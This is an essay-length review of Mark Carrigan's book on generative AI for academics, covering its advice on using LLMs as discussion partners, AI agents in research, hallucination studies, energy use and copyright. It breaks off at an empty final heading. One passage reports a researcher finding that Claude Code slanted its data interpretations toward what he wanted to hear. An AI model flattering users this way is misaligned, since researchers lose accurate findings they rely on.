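# Mark Carrigan's "Generative AI for Academics": its arguments and reception

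## The book and its central argument

*Generative AI for Academics* is a guide to the scholarly use of generative AI, software that produces text, images or other material in response to instructions. Its author, Mark Carrigan, is a digital sociologist at the University of Manchester. Sage published the book on 18 December 2024 with a copyright date of 2025, so readers cite it under both years. Carrigan writes mostly about large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. LLMs underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which he usually calls conversational agents. He wants academics to be able to use them without handing over their thinking.

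Carrigan trained as a philosopher and sociologist and, according to the University of Manchester's *Personal profile* of him, took his doctorate at Warwick in 2014. He had already written a similar handbook, *Social Media for Academics*, first published in 2016. When he announced *Generative AI for Academics* to a mailing list of internet researchers, a week before it came out, he said it drew on "a year of experimentation with LLMs" and combined sociological analysis with practical exploration, much as the earlier book had. He experimented informally, trying the systems in his own work and thinking about what happened.

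Carrigan's *Generative AI for Academics* (2024) has 192 pages, and Sage sells it to professional and scholarly readers in higher education. The first three of its eight chapters give background on universities, reflexivity (a sociological term explained below) and ethics. The next four are about practice and are titled "Thinking", "Collaborating", "Communication" and "Engagement", which is about reaching the public. The final chapter discusses academic futures. A University of Pennsylvania reviewer notes that readers can start with whichever chapter they need, in a passage that Carrigan reposted in *From Tool to Interlocutor* (2026).

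Neither teaching nor administration has its own chapter. This is a little surprising, since most of the early alarm about ChatGPT in universities was about student essays, and Carrigan had said that the challenge extended to administration. Teaching comes up in the last chapter, but the practical advice is for academics as thinkers, writers and colleagues.

### How an LLM produces text

Carrigan's case depends on the fact that these systems write by predicting what comes next. Developers train a model on enormous quantities of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it becomes good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. To write, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A later stage, post-training, turns this predictor into something that answers questions and follows instructions. Work on improving models increasingly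 concentrates on that stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article about an international scientific assessment.

The model continues a text that includes the user's message and everything earlier in the conversation. A bare question leaves a huge range of plausible continuations, and the most likely ones are generic. A page of background, with a purpose, some constraints and an example, narrows the range a great deal. The same process produces hallucinations, the false statements and invented sources that an LLM presents as fact, because the model generates likely text, which is often but not necessarily true. Carrigan writes on page 47 that the systems "do not know anything in the human sense of the term", as quoted in *Currently reading “Generative AI for Academics” by Carrigan (2024)*, a detailed set of reading notes by Mirjam Sophia Glessmer, who blogs about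 oceanography and teaching.

### Tool and interlocutor

A researcher with a half-formed argument for a paper uses an LLM as a tool when she pastes in her notes and asks it to produce an introduction. On Glessmer's reading of the book, people treat something as a tool when the end does not matter enough to them to do the job personally and well, perhaps because they are short of time or the job bores them.

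Now suppose she explains the argument to the LLM instead and asks for its assessment. The reply is fluent but slightly wrong, because it addresses a more familiar point than the one she had in mind. To correct it, she has to explain the difference, which she may never have put into words before. The next reply is closer and reveals a gap between two of her steps, which she either fills or finds she can't. This is what Carrigan means by treating the LLM as an interlocutor, a partner in discussion. Each round makes her state more exactly what she wants, and most of the intellectual gain comes from that effort, even if she never uses a sentence the LLM wrote.

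It follows that academics should "think with GenAI rather than using it as a substitute for thought" (p. 72), the line that readers of the book quote most. An LLM used this way may save no time. Carrigan's *Ten arguments about scholarly use of LLMs*, a list he had Claude 3.5 compile from his notes, includes the point that good use often takes more mental effort than working without an LLM. The list also distinguishes doing more in less time from doing richer work, and warns academics against making the first their main aim, because universities already reward output too much.

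The argument contains two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that putting a vague idea into exact words improves the idea. Many writers would agree, and it would apply equally to a letter to a friend. The second is that a conversational agent gives good results only to someone who has done that work. If the second claim is true, an LLM differs from a notebook in that better wording immediately improves what the writer gets back, and careless wording makes it worse.

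Carrigan came to see how much his argument depended on the claim about the machine. In *LLMs become more dangerous as they rapidly get easier to use*, a post from the second half of 2025, he calls the need to explain oneself the "burden of articulation" and describes it as a necessary condition for responsible use. By then newer models could often infer what a user wanted from very little. He still thought conversation got the most out of them, but users no longer needed it to get something usable. The claim about people still holds, but the book's argument had relied partly on a penalty for carelessness, and that penalty has shrunk.

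An obvious objection is that academics could talk to their colleagues instead. Carrigan does not deny this. In Glessmer's reconstruction, he answers that colleagues are often unavailable, and often preoccupied when they are available, so LLMs should be compared with the conversations academics actually get. This seems to justify using an LLM to supplement colleagues, but it would not justify a department in which people had stopped reading each other's drafts.

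### The 2023 post

The contrast on page 72 predates the book. On 14 August 2023 Carrigan posted a short list, *9 ways to use use conversational agents as a tool for thinking*, whose full title continues "rather than a substitute for thought". He was still willing to call conversational agents a tool then, but the uses he listed, such as bringing out hidden assumptions and exposing gaps in an argument, are already those of a discussion partner.

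Carrigan (2023) gave a fuller statement two weeks later in *Superficial engagement with generative AI masks its potential contribution*, a post on the London School of Economics' Impact Blog. He criticised fellow critical scholars for sharing feeble answers from ChatGPT as proof that it was worthless. He noticed that their prompts were all extremely brief, gave no context, did not indicate what sort of result they expected, and contained no examples. He argued that the poor answers were therefore "not the devastating critique that these scholars seemingly imagine". He advised readers to approach the system as they would a blog post rather than a tweet, and to hold a conversation with it instead of issuing a single instruction.

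Carrigan had been politically critical of the platform companies and inclined to explain LLMs away as "autocomplete on steroids", until he started working with ChatGPT 4 and found its usefulness "genuinely shocking". His claims for the systems were still fairly modest. He called ChatGPT and Claude "quasi-intelligent interlocutors", said he did not believe they were or ever could be artificial general intelligence, and thought a human partner would always be more enjoyable and usually more productive. He also told academics not to use the systems unless they would do so reflexively and accountably. Anyone who used them merely to offload unwanted tasks, he warned, would get "a mediocre version of what you would have done anyway", only faster.

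This is a convincing reply to a bad test, because a thin answer to a thin prompt reveals little about what a system can do. But someone who blames the prompt for every bad answer and credits the model for every good one could never count any result against the model. Carrigan doesn't go that far. He grants that the systems have "profound limits" and are unreliable however one uses them. Still, his evidence that careful dialogue improves the quality of scholarship was his own experience.

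### Reflexivity

Carrigan took "reflexive", the most theoretical term in his argument, from Margaret Archer, the British sociologist whose literary executor he now is. In *Making our Way through the World* (2007), Archer defines reflexivity as the regular exercise of people's ability "to consider themselves in relation to their (social) contexts and vice versa". People do this mainly through what she calls the internal conversation, in which they silently ask and answer questions about what they care about, what their situation allows and what they should do. Carrigan uses the term more narrowly in the book, to mean deliberately examining one's own practice, reasons and circumstances when taking up a technology.

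In one of Archer's examples, a person assembling a flat-pack wardrobe asks "What comes next?" and looks in the manual. Archer counts this as only weakly reflexive, because the person consults a rule-book instead of deliberating. An academic who asks an LLM for an answer and accepts it is in much the same position, while one who argues with the answer and has to work out why it is inadequate is closer to what Archer meant by reflexivity.

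Archer also explains why new technology should call for reflexivity. Routines work in recurrent, predictable circumstances but fail people in novel ones. By August 2023, Carrigan had applied a similar idea to LLMs in *Sociotechnical change as an invitation to reflexivity*, which draws on the sociologist Noortje Marres. Marres links two older ideas: that breakdowns make technology visible, and that disrupted routines prompt people to account for what they normally do without comment. Carrigan suggested that generative AI invites academics, without compelling them, to look again at how they take notes, draft and read, and gives them some chance to steer the change.

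Carrigan wants all this examination to lead to sensible habits. He writes on page 31 that he wants use of generative AI to become "routine without it becoming thoughtless", a line that his collaborator Milan Stürmer highlights in a review. On some accounts of reflexivity, this would be a contradiction. In *The Reflexive Imperative and its Relationship to the Morphogenetic Approach*, a blog post from his doctoral years, Carrigan (2013) explained that the sociologists Anthony Giddens and Ulrich Beck treat tradition and reflexivity as a trade-off. Archer argues instead that people must monitor even a traditional practice if they are to perform it competently and cope when something goes wrong. On that view, an academic can open Claude every morning out of habit and still notice when they are relying on it to think for them.

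### Between the enthusiasts and the critics

Carrigan's announcement of *Generative AI for Academics* on his website is much more enthusiastic than the book's cover text. He wrote twice of "vast opportunities" and of charting "an ambitious course" towards AI systems becoming "trusted partners" in scholarly cooperation. He also mentioned the economic interests behind the hype and the risks of uncritical adoption, but described the opportunities in stronger terms. The blurb he posted in May 2024 is plainer, and the published version, which shares its wording, has none of these phrases. It presents the LLM as a research assistant and omits the word "interlocutors", which appears in the announcement, so it leaves out the book's central idea.

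Blurbs are advertising, so the difference is weak evidence of the book's position. The quoted pages are better evidence, and in them Carrigan is cautious. On page 27, for instance, he recommends looking for practices that realise the opportunities "while reducing exposure to the risks".

In May 2024 Carrigan discussed *Co-Intelligence*, a bestselling guide to working with AI by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. He agreed with much of the practical advice, including the suggestion that a long list of mediocre AI-generated ideas can help a person find a better one. He objected to Mollick's speculation that some people may have a "natural (or learned) gift" for working with LLMs. In *Prompt engineering is an expression of cultural capital*, Carrigan (2024) replied that the gift is mostly cultural capital, the sociologists' term for the education and fluency that help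 people get on in institutions. Articulate people get better results from LLMs, as they already do from universities and employers, so LLMs may widen existing inequalities.

He applied this to himself. Twenty years of blogging had taught him to turn a vague intuition into paragraphs quickly, and arguments with the education researcher Helen Beetham had made him realise "how unusual I am in what I'm coming to conversational agents with". The admission is awkward because he generalises from a year of his own experiments. It weakens the book less than it would a guide for the general public, because academics write for a living, though not all of them write easily or enjoy it. In *Why prompting should not be our focus when teaching students about AI*, Carrigan (2026) still maintains that what people call prompting is largely ordinary literacy, and that the word hides who has had the chance to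 acquire that literacy.

Dan McQuillan takes the opposing view in *Resisting AI* (2022), which presents AI as an upgrade to existing bureaucracy that lends itself to fascist ends. In their review, also titled *Resisting AI*, Stürmer and Carrigan (2023) praised the book's explanations of machine learning and took seriously its warnings about welfare systems that entrench old injustices. But they thought the link to fascism was tenuous and the proposed alternatives nebulous. McQuillan's advice seemed to them to amount to "Don't do it". They accepted that he might be right but found the answer "intellectually unsatisfying".

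A year later, in *Against Dan McQuillan’s AI realism and for Holly Lewis’s AI realism*, Carrigan (2024) complained more sharply that people who explain away what LLMs can do as a matter of principle end up ignoring evidence. He did not want to accept the hype, but he saw no merit in simply inverting it. He sided with Holly Lewis, who asks critics in her essay *Toward AI Realism* (2024), published in the journal Spectre, to learn how the models work and to examine their own intuitions, including hostile ones.

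The dispute continues. In Binz et al. (2025), four groups of scientists debated the use of LLMs in research. One held that working with an LLM is not fundamentally different from working with a human collaborator, and another that researchers often misuse and overhype the systems. Carrigan would accept part of each view, but he has acknowledged a risk in this middle position. In the post on Lewis, he argued that engaging with LLMs can reduce the problems they cause in universities, "even if there are significant risks of normalisation", since academics who show how to use the systems well also help to make their use ordinary. He knew that the same thing could happen to an individual. On page 61 of the book, in a passage that Glessmer quotes, he admits that he might have felt differently about the ethics of generative AI if he had thought hard about them before he started using it.

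## What it tells academics to do and to avoid

Most of Carrigan's practical advice is about how to try LLMs out sensibly. He tells academics to work out what they need to know and why, and to reexamine workflows they take for granted, but he doesn't expect them to follow every new release. On pages 38 and 39 he gives six "principles for experimentation", each addressing a fairly predictable mistake. Glessmer lists them in her notes.

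1. Articulate your expectations. LLM prose is fluent, so someone who has not decided what a good result would look like will tend to accept whatever comes back.
2. Be as precise as possible with prompts. Otherwise the user may blame the system for a generic answer. In 2023 Carrigan often gave Claude whole blog posts and journal articles as background to his questions.
3. Be patient. People who stop after two bad afternoons have found out very little.
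4. Learn from others in a similar field. Generic tips ignore what counts as good work in a particular discipline.
5. Learn from yourself, and keep a written record so that you can. Memory favours the impressive successes over the hour spent correcting a bad table.
6. Develop ethical awareness. Otherwise a person gets used to the technology first and looks for reasons afterwards.

Glessmer suggests doing the ethical thinking before any experiments, which, as Carrigan admits, is not the order he followed.

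Page 104 lists questions for anyone considering a particular use of generative AI. Would it save time, and what would you do with the time? Would it be difficult to start, and what else would you need? Would it solve a problem, and is there an easier way to solve it? Would it make you uncomfortable?

The follow-up questions matter most. Saving an hour on meeting notes is not much of a gain if the hour is spent in more meetings. When people compare a new routine with the old one, they also tend to leave out the weekend they spent setting it up. Sometimes a template or a phone call would have been enough.

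Carrigan asks readers who feel discomfort about using the technology, "Does this reflect a specific ethical concern or a vague intuition?" He returns to this question on page 109, when discussing whether to let an LLM communicate with people on one's behalf, and encourages readers to say what they object to and whether they think the practice does any harm. This is useful against mere squeamishness, but it puts the burden of explanation on the person who objects. Carrigan is patient with vague intuitions that might develop into a paper, and unease about a technology might deserve the same patience.

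### Thinking with a draft

The practices for thinking come closest to Carrigan's idea of the LLM as a partner in discussion. One is rubber-ducking, which he takes from software developers, who explain a problem aloud to a rubber duck and often find the answer while explaining. In *Four Ways to Use LLMs as a writing partner*, an extract from a separate manuscript about writing with AI, Carrigan adds that an LLM, unlike the duck, can reply. It can comment on the problem or play a role that gives the discussion some structure.

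Carrigan also uses LLMs to record passing ideas before he forgets them. *How to enjoy writing #14* (Carrigan, 2024) quotes a passage from chapter 4 in which he describes speaking to ChatGPT's phone app, whose speech recognition he found far more reliable than any he had used before. Talking makes it easy to capture both an idea and the reason it seemed interesting, and the reason is usually what people forget. Glessmer, who has used her blog this way for a decade, grants that an LLM can probably help too.

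Another technique is to ask an LLM to summarise a draft and use its mistakes to find gaps in the text, as Stephen Heard explains in a review that Carrigan reposted in *Two reviews of Generative AI for Academics*. Carrigan had Claude summarise his manuscript on writing when he was halfway through it, and valued the summary as a "representation" of his argument that added nothing to it. He says writers lose track of what they are saying after months on a project, partly because the argument changes as they write. He suggests varying the LLM's role between a critical reviewer who looks for holes, a supervisor who builds up the writer's confidence, and a collaborator from another discipline who has joined late.

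Suppose a sociologist has drafted a paper arguing that volunteers leave food banks because they have to enforce eligibility rules against the people they came to help. She pastes the draft into a chatbot and asks for the paper's main argument in three sentences, without saying what she thinks it is. In the summary she gets back, volunteers leave because of heavy workloads and poor support.

If she told the LLM that this is wrong and explained her point, it would produce a correct summary, but the draft would be no better. Instead she goes back to the text. The introduction has two pages on burnout, which she included only to reject it as an explanation, but she never says so. Enforcing the rules first comes up on page nine, in a subordinate clause. She puts her claim on the first page, says outright that workload does not explain her interviews, and cuts most of the burnout literature. She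 then asks for a summary in a new conversation, where the LLM can't draw on anything she typed earlier, and this time her claim comes first.

The LLM may have made the error itself, so she has to check the draft before changing it. A good summary doesn't prove much either, since a capable model can reconstruct an argument that a tired reviewer couldn't follow. The test probably gets less sensitive as models improve, but people still use it. *An internal experiment as an AI-skeptic* (2026) recommends asking an LLM to state the main point of each paragraph in a sentence, but only after writing a first draft in one's own words, however painful that draft is to read.

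Carrigan is more wary of asking an LLM for an outline. He warns that students with sprawling projects may welcome one because it gets them started, but then stick to it rigidly.

### Colleagues, email and the public

In collaborative work, Carrigan mostly uses the LLM to support a conversation between people by taking notes, picking out key points and giving feedback on whether a message is clear. It can also review and challenge a research plan, though he is wary of having it draw conclusions from research data. In his 2023 post he endorsed the advice of Inger Mewburn, who writes about research careers, to imagine ChatGPT as a talented but easily misled intern with a tendency to be sexist and racist. The comparison implies that it should not write to a funder, for example, without supervision.

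The publisher's description promises relief from "communication burdens" and cautions against over-reliance. In *Using Generative AI for functional rather than expressive writing*, Carrigan draws the line between the two kinds of writing named in the title. Functional documents, such as reports, summaries and abstracts, describe what someone has done or will do, while expressive writing engages the writer. He is comfortable relying on an LLM for first drafts of most functional documents, partly because he finds abstracts draining and isn't good at writing them.

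Carrigan gives the example of asking Claude for a 150-word abstract. He says what the article is about, names the journal, supplies the full text, describes what a reader should learn from the abstract, and adds a sample abstract if he has one. To write these instructions, he had to decide what a good abstract looks like, which he had never done before. He now finds it easier to write abstracts himself.

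Email fits this distinction less well, because a routine message to a colleague is also part of a relationship. The Conversation's *Just looping you in* (2026) warns that letting AI write emails might create more work. A message that takes the sender five seconds still takes each recipient a minute to read, and some of them will use an LLM to reply at length. Carrigan's question about saving time should cover the recipients' time as well as the sender's.

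Carrigan's advice is most procedural on public engagement. He reuses four questions from his earlier work on social media: who the likely readers are, what platform they use and what kinds of interaction it allows, why they should connect with the scholar, and how the scholar will go about it. Once a scholar has answered these, an LLM can draft a blog post or a talk from an existing paper. Glessmer, who in general would never let an LLM write for her, thinks this may not be a bad idea. She notes that moving work between formats takes an enormous amount of time, and that academics may not notice because it has always taken that long.

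### Literature searches and new slides

Carrigan's advice on finding literature depends on the reader's own habits. He discusses using LLMs to find and summarise research, but tells anyone at risk of letting the summaries replace their reading to "avoid asking conversational agents to help you find research literature" (p. 81). He does not object to algorithms in literature searches, and reminds readers that Google Scholar already uses AI to decide what they see. Invented references are a separate problem. Even if every reference were accurate, a scholar who stopped reading would lose the means of judging the summaries. The advice is hard to apply because academics have to predict whether they will go on to read the papers, and those facing a deadline are poor judges of that.

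Carrigan bases his limit on slides on his own practice. He lets an LLM draft slides for work he has talked about many times, but not for work he has never presented, because "this feels like it would be substituting the system's voice for my own". Scholars decide what their work is about and what to leave out by preparing a first talk. By the tenth talk, they have made those decisions and can see immediately when a slide doesn't reflect them.

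In *Finding Joy in the Mud*, from the writing manuscript, Carrigan distinguishes between struggling to express an idea and having nothing to say. He thinks an LLM may help with the first but should not make up for the second. The slides suggest a useful refinement of his division between functional and expressive writing, which is that whether a document is safe to delegate depends less on its type than on whether its author has already done the thinking.

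### What changes with AI agents

All this advice assumes that a person types something, reads the reply and types again. An AI agent carries out a multi-step task by itself, using software tools. By early 2026 social scientists were writing about agents with some astonishment. *The train has left the station* (Messing and Tucker, 2026), an article for the Brookings Institution, reported that an agent had produced in under an hour a twenty-page analysis of how businesses responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with statistics, charts and replication files. Turning a bare implementation of a statistical method into a documented software package took just over a day.

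They describe a workflow quite unlike chat. The researcher writes a file of instructions, and the agent returns a detailed plan, which the researcher approves or changes. The agent then searches for papers and data, writes and runs the code, corrects errors and drafts the report. The researcher looks over the results and asks for more.

Several of the six principles apply even more strongly to agents. A vague request to a chatbot produces one poor reply, but an agent can produce twenty pages based on a misunderstanding. Messing asked an agent to clean up some files and it deleted half the data, which he later recovered. Academics who use agents also still learn from others in the field. Messing and Tucker copied five of their rules word for word from the political scientist Andy Hall.

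Researchers who use agents now need a written record for technical reasons. An agent's work gets worse over a long session, so they have it log its decisions. Sant'Anna's *My Claude Code Setup* (2026), a guide for academics from November, begins with the same problem between sessions, when Claude no longer has access to the reason for an earlier choice of notation. These logs mainly help the agent continue its work, whereas Carrigan wanted a record that the academic would learn from.

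Carrigan's question about saving time also needs to be asked again. Messing and Tucker expect to spend much more time reviewing output. They cite METR, a research non-profit, which found that AI slowed professional developers fixing small bugs in familiar code, though its later update found the opposite.

Precise instructions are no longer evidence that a person has thought precisely about what they want. In *Coding Agents for Academic Research*, the political scientist Ventura describes how he needed a published study to replicate and was short of time. He had Claude Code search hundreds of papers in eight journals and score them on statistical power, effect size and other criteria. The instructions were precise and ran to about 900 lines, but he credits Claude Code with writing them.

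Chatbots have moved in the same direction. *Social Science in the Age of AI*, a set of training slides from the Scottish Graduate School of Social Science, describes asking ChatGPT to help brainstorm an essay on welfare conditionality. ChatGPT searched the web, found 35 sources and returned 2,253 words, with points to make and texts to cite in each section. A student who wants Carrigan's kind of conversation now has to ask for it and then turn down the work the chatbot offers.

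The warning about literature becomes harder to follow because the software that shortlists papers can also write the literature review without the scholar opening any of them. Using it to screen hundreds of papers for one worth replicating is reasonable, and no human could have read them all in the time. Routine administration is an easier case because little scholarship is at stake. Glennon's *They're Here! Meet Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes an agent that Syracuse University's IT service offers staff, which can run on a schedule and deal with a busy Teams channel that someone would otherwise scroll through every Monday.

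The limit on slides also applies to findings. In *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, Pepinsky (2026) found that Claude Code cleaned data and ran regressions better and faster than he could. When it interpreted the results, it made provocative errors that seemed to match what he wanted to hear. He concluded that researchers should use agents for tasks that follow rules, but not for arguments or interpretations. Carrigan's position is similar, but his reason is different. Pepinsky's reason is the errors, which he observed in models from January 2026 and which better models may not make. Carrigan's reason would still apply to better models, because it concerns what scholars fail to work out when AI does the interpreting.

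Alexander Kustov of the University of Notre Dame would probably find both too cautious. His *Academics Need to Wake Up on AI* (2026) argues that AI can already do most social science research tasks, including literature reviews and conceptual synthesis, better than the average professor worldwide. He considers the real science to be the question, the analysis plan and the analysis, and the thirty-page paper to be a dying format. If he is right, academics who insist on drafting everything themselves are protecting a skill that matters less than it did. But someone still has to choose the question and judge the answer, and Kustov's comparison does not show how people would learn to do that without the reading and drafting. Marcus Birkenkrahe, an academic who uses AI heavily in his teaching, had a similar worry after watching a colleague generate manuscripts with agents. In *The babysitter problem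 in AI-assisted research* (2026), he wrote that he was troubled by the opacity and "the loss of process", not by the productivity.

Most academics were not working this way in early 2026. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists from February and March. It found that 81% had tried generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That share was 39% among economists and 4% in education, the field in which Carrigan lectures. Anthropic sells Claude Code and recruited people by offering subscriptions, so the sample probably overrepresents enthusiasts, although the question didn't cover people who used agents only through desktop apps. The figures have very likely risen since. The most common use of AI was writing code for data analysis, which has no chapter in Carrigan's book. Only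 a third of AI users had ever used it to draft prose.

Some people who use agents also still talk ideas through with AI. In *A relational approach to agentic AI in social science research*, the sociologist Davidson discloses how he wrote the essay in spring 2026. He talked the idea through aloud with ChatGPT, which took notes, and asked it to suggest a structure. This helped him refine the idea, but he ignored the suggested structure and wrote the essay himself in Word. He then used Claude Code to help convert the file, fix the references and put the essay online. Carrigan could have used this as an example in his book.

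Carrigan's own use of AI fits his advice less neatly. In *The productivity gains of agentic AI are starting to show*, Carrigan (2026) described using several Claude agents to design an ebook from his blog, something he had vaguely wanted for years and "never would have got round to". The questions on page 104 don't quite fit such a project, since it saves no time he would otherwise have spent. He wrote that a friend's phrase for people who work this way, "arm chair generals", captured his experience. The phrase suggests giving orders to the AI rather than talking to it as an interlocutor.

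## Its claims about AI's limits, harms and effects on universities

Carrigan's caution depends partly on claims about what LLMs can't do, which he formed while using the models of 2023 and 2024. One is that LLMs hallucinate. On page 47 he writes that these systems know nothing "in the human sense" and warns that their skill with complex queries "can make it feel as if they know everything". Glessmer takes the book to mean that LLMs will keep hallucinating however good they get.

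The best counterargument is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), three of whose four authors work at OpenAI. They agree that a base model, before post-training, will make some things up. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model has to learn them one by one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the researchers expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts seen only once is a good estimate of how much the model has not seen.

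But they argue that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models" and persist afterwards largely because of how developers test models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that says it doesn't know. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, and deducting nine points for each mistake. A guess with an 80% chance of being right would then lose a point on average, so the model would score higher by saying "I don't know". Their example of a model that never hallucinates is a little weak, since it only looks up a fixed set of answers, does sums and otherwise says it doesn't know, so it couldn't discuss an academic's draft.

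Some recent models do decline to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right. No model got more than 68% of the questions right. But progress is uneven. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 answered more often when it was uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%.

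Academics have most to fear from invented references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without searching the web. Overall, 55% of the responses were invented references. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35%, and only 32% of their responses were right in every detail. Models often named a real paper and its first author but made up the co-authors. Claude Opus 4.8 invented the fewest references, 10%, but declined to answer about half the time. Kalai and his co-authors want tests to reward roughly this behaviour.

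This was a harsh test, since most people now use models that can search. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that 3–13% of the web addresses cited by searching models had probably never existed. Giving three of the models a tool to check their links cut the share of dead links to under 1%. But training models with search tools may lead them to invent more references when they can't search. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) found that newer Chinese models, tested offline, cited far more than older ones and so gave more invented references per answer. It conjectures that the models had learned to cite while they could search and kept doing so when they couldn't.

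Carrigan is therefore right in practice, and academics still have to check every reference. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that models will always invent references. Carrigan also makes the philosophical point on page 47 that models don't know anything in the human sense. No error rate could refute this, because a model could lack that kind of knowledge even if it never invented a reference.

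### Whose writing the models learned from

Carrigan also worries that a small minority of internet users write most of what is online, and that "those whose privilege enables them to shout the loudest" dominate the training data (p. 49). He calls the models "predominantly Anglophone snapshots of a digitalised culture" (p. 50). English did predominate in the training data of GPT-3, the 2020 model from which the first ChatGPT descended, making up about 93% of the words according to OpenAI. Leading developers now rarely publish such breakdowns.

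The bias towards the loudest also appears in invented references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. When an invented reference named a real scholar, that scholar had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than scholars named in comparable real references. Male names were also somewhat overrepresented. The genuine references in the same papers leaned towards prominent authors too, which matters more because there are far more genuine references and nobody will correct them.

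On the other hand, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in a study of three preprint repositories that LLM use lowers barriers for non-native English speakers and leads researchers to more diverse earlier work. Four researchers worked on both studies, so the contrasting findings don't come from rival groups. Perhaps authors who let an invented reference through also accept the model's other suggestions uncritically, while more careful authors use it to search more widely. Carrigan's description of the data still seems fair, but a model trained mostly on English can also help people who find English hard to write.

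### Interpreting data

Carrigan objects on pages 96 and 97 to letting an LLM draw conclusions from research data, because its reasons are opaque, its results are hard to reproduce, and its reliance on past text will tend to "squeeze out interpretations which don't fit with past trends". Glessmer and Rachel Forsyth had already finished an article advising researchers not to use generative AI to analyse qualitative data, such as interviews. When Glessmer read these pages, she felt that Carrigan had written their article before they did.

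Nguyen and Welch reached the same conclusion, according to Glessmer (2025) in *Currently reading Nguyen & Welch (2025)*, partly because different prompts produce different results. An open letter with 419 signatories in 38 countries went further and called generative AI "inappropriate in all phases of reflexive qualitative analysis", the kind in which researchers treat their own perspective as part of the interpretation. Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, replies that researchers' findings when they use AI carefully contradict the claim that it can't make meaning. Ernst and Treude (2026) take a more moderate view in *GenAI Is No Silver Bullet for Qualitative Research in Software Engineering*. They think that people who expect AI to automate qualitative analysis are generalising from narrow successes, and that any use has to suit the particular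 data.

Some of the three objections have weakened more than others over time, and reproducibility is the easiest to address. *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?* points out that many models are open, local and configurable, and a researcher who keeps one on her own computer can rerun an analysis without worrying that a company has changed the model. She still can't see why the model grouped two interviews together. Older software also influences results, and Wheeler (2026), in *Technological reflexivity in practice*, examines how two established analysis packages do so alongside ChatGPT.

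Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Nguyen-Trung & Friese (2026)*, passes on a further objection, that asking a model to note recurring ideas is useless because it can't store anything for later steps. This is out of date, since AI agents now write notes to files and read them back. Nguyen-Trung and Friese are more nuanced than most, but they too think that generative AI can't replace traditional qualitative analysis.

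The claim about conventional readings needs the most care, because AI has since done unconventional mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to certain problems. Scott Aaronson reports in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the proof's construction completely new. This suggests that training on past text does not confine a model to conventional ideas.

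But Carrigan's claim was about interpreting data, and the proof doesn't refute it. Software can verify even a strange-looking proof, so developers can reward models for strange but correct ones, but nothing comparable can verify an unusual reading of an interview. It is less clear whether models do favour the conventional reading. The errors that Pepinsky caught in Claude Code's interpretations suggest a bias more towards what the researcher wants to hear than towards past trends, though that is one person's experience.

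### Energy and intellectual property

According to Glessmer's summary, Carrigan argues that widespread uptake of generative AI would be an environmental catastrophe. She also points out that academics need practice to use the systems well, and that this practice uses more energy and water. Carrigan's own method adds to the problem, since a long discussion with a whole article pasted in takes more computing than a single question.

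Each person's use of AI nevertheless takes little electricity. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, an academic who sent fifty prompts every working day would use about three kilowatt-hours a year, a trivial amount compared with heating an office. Long documents and agents would raise the figure, perhaps by a lot. The total used by data centres is more worrying. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that they had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected that to more than double by 2030. Much of this computing is unrelated to chatbots or scholarship.

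Jon Ippolito, whose summary of the evidence Glessmer recommends, stresses that companies disclose so little that only estimates are possible, and that the effects are very local. Data centres strain Ireland's water and grid much more than Norway's. The evidence therefore doesn't support the word "catastrophe", at least for academic use, though growing demand gives Carrigan some reason to worry. Glessmer suggests that not everyone needs to become proficient with generative AI, just as not everyone needs to build their own violin.

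The book's other major criticism is that generative AI depends on the "mass enclosure" of intellectual property. The term compares companies that build private products from everybody's writing to the landowners who fenced off common land. Glessmer agrees ("Yep") but does not elaborate.

The courts have been more ambivalent. In June 2025 a US federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic's training of models on books was fair use, but that its building of a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion for the piracy, not the training, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The case supports Carrigan if he meant that companies took the material without asking, but largely contradicts him if he meant that the law would treat this as theft, although the ruling binds no other court. Academics face a further difficulty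 because many have signed their copyright over to publishers. Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, sold Microsoft access to its content in 2024, and some of its authors learned of the deal only afterwards.

Carrigan admits on page 61 that he considered the ethics only after he had started using the systems. He realised this late in the writing, when he had a year's practice and a nearly finished book, both of which gave him a motive to find these harms tolerable. The admission doesn't show that he weighed them wrongly, but readers can reasonably discount his conclusion a little. Glessmer replies that people can break habits when they have good reason to. Her example, taken from the book, is that academics once regarded constant conference travel as normal and many have since cut back.

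### Detection and trust

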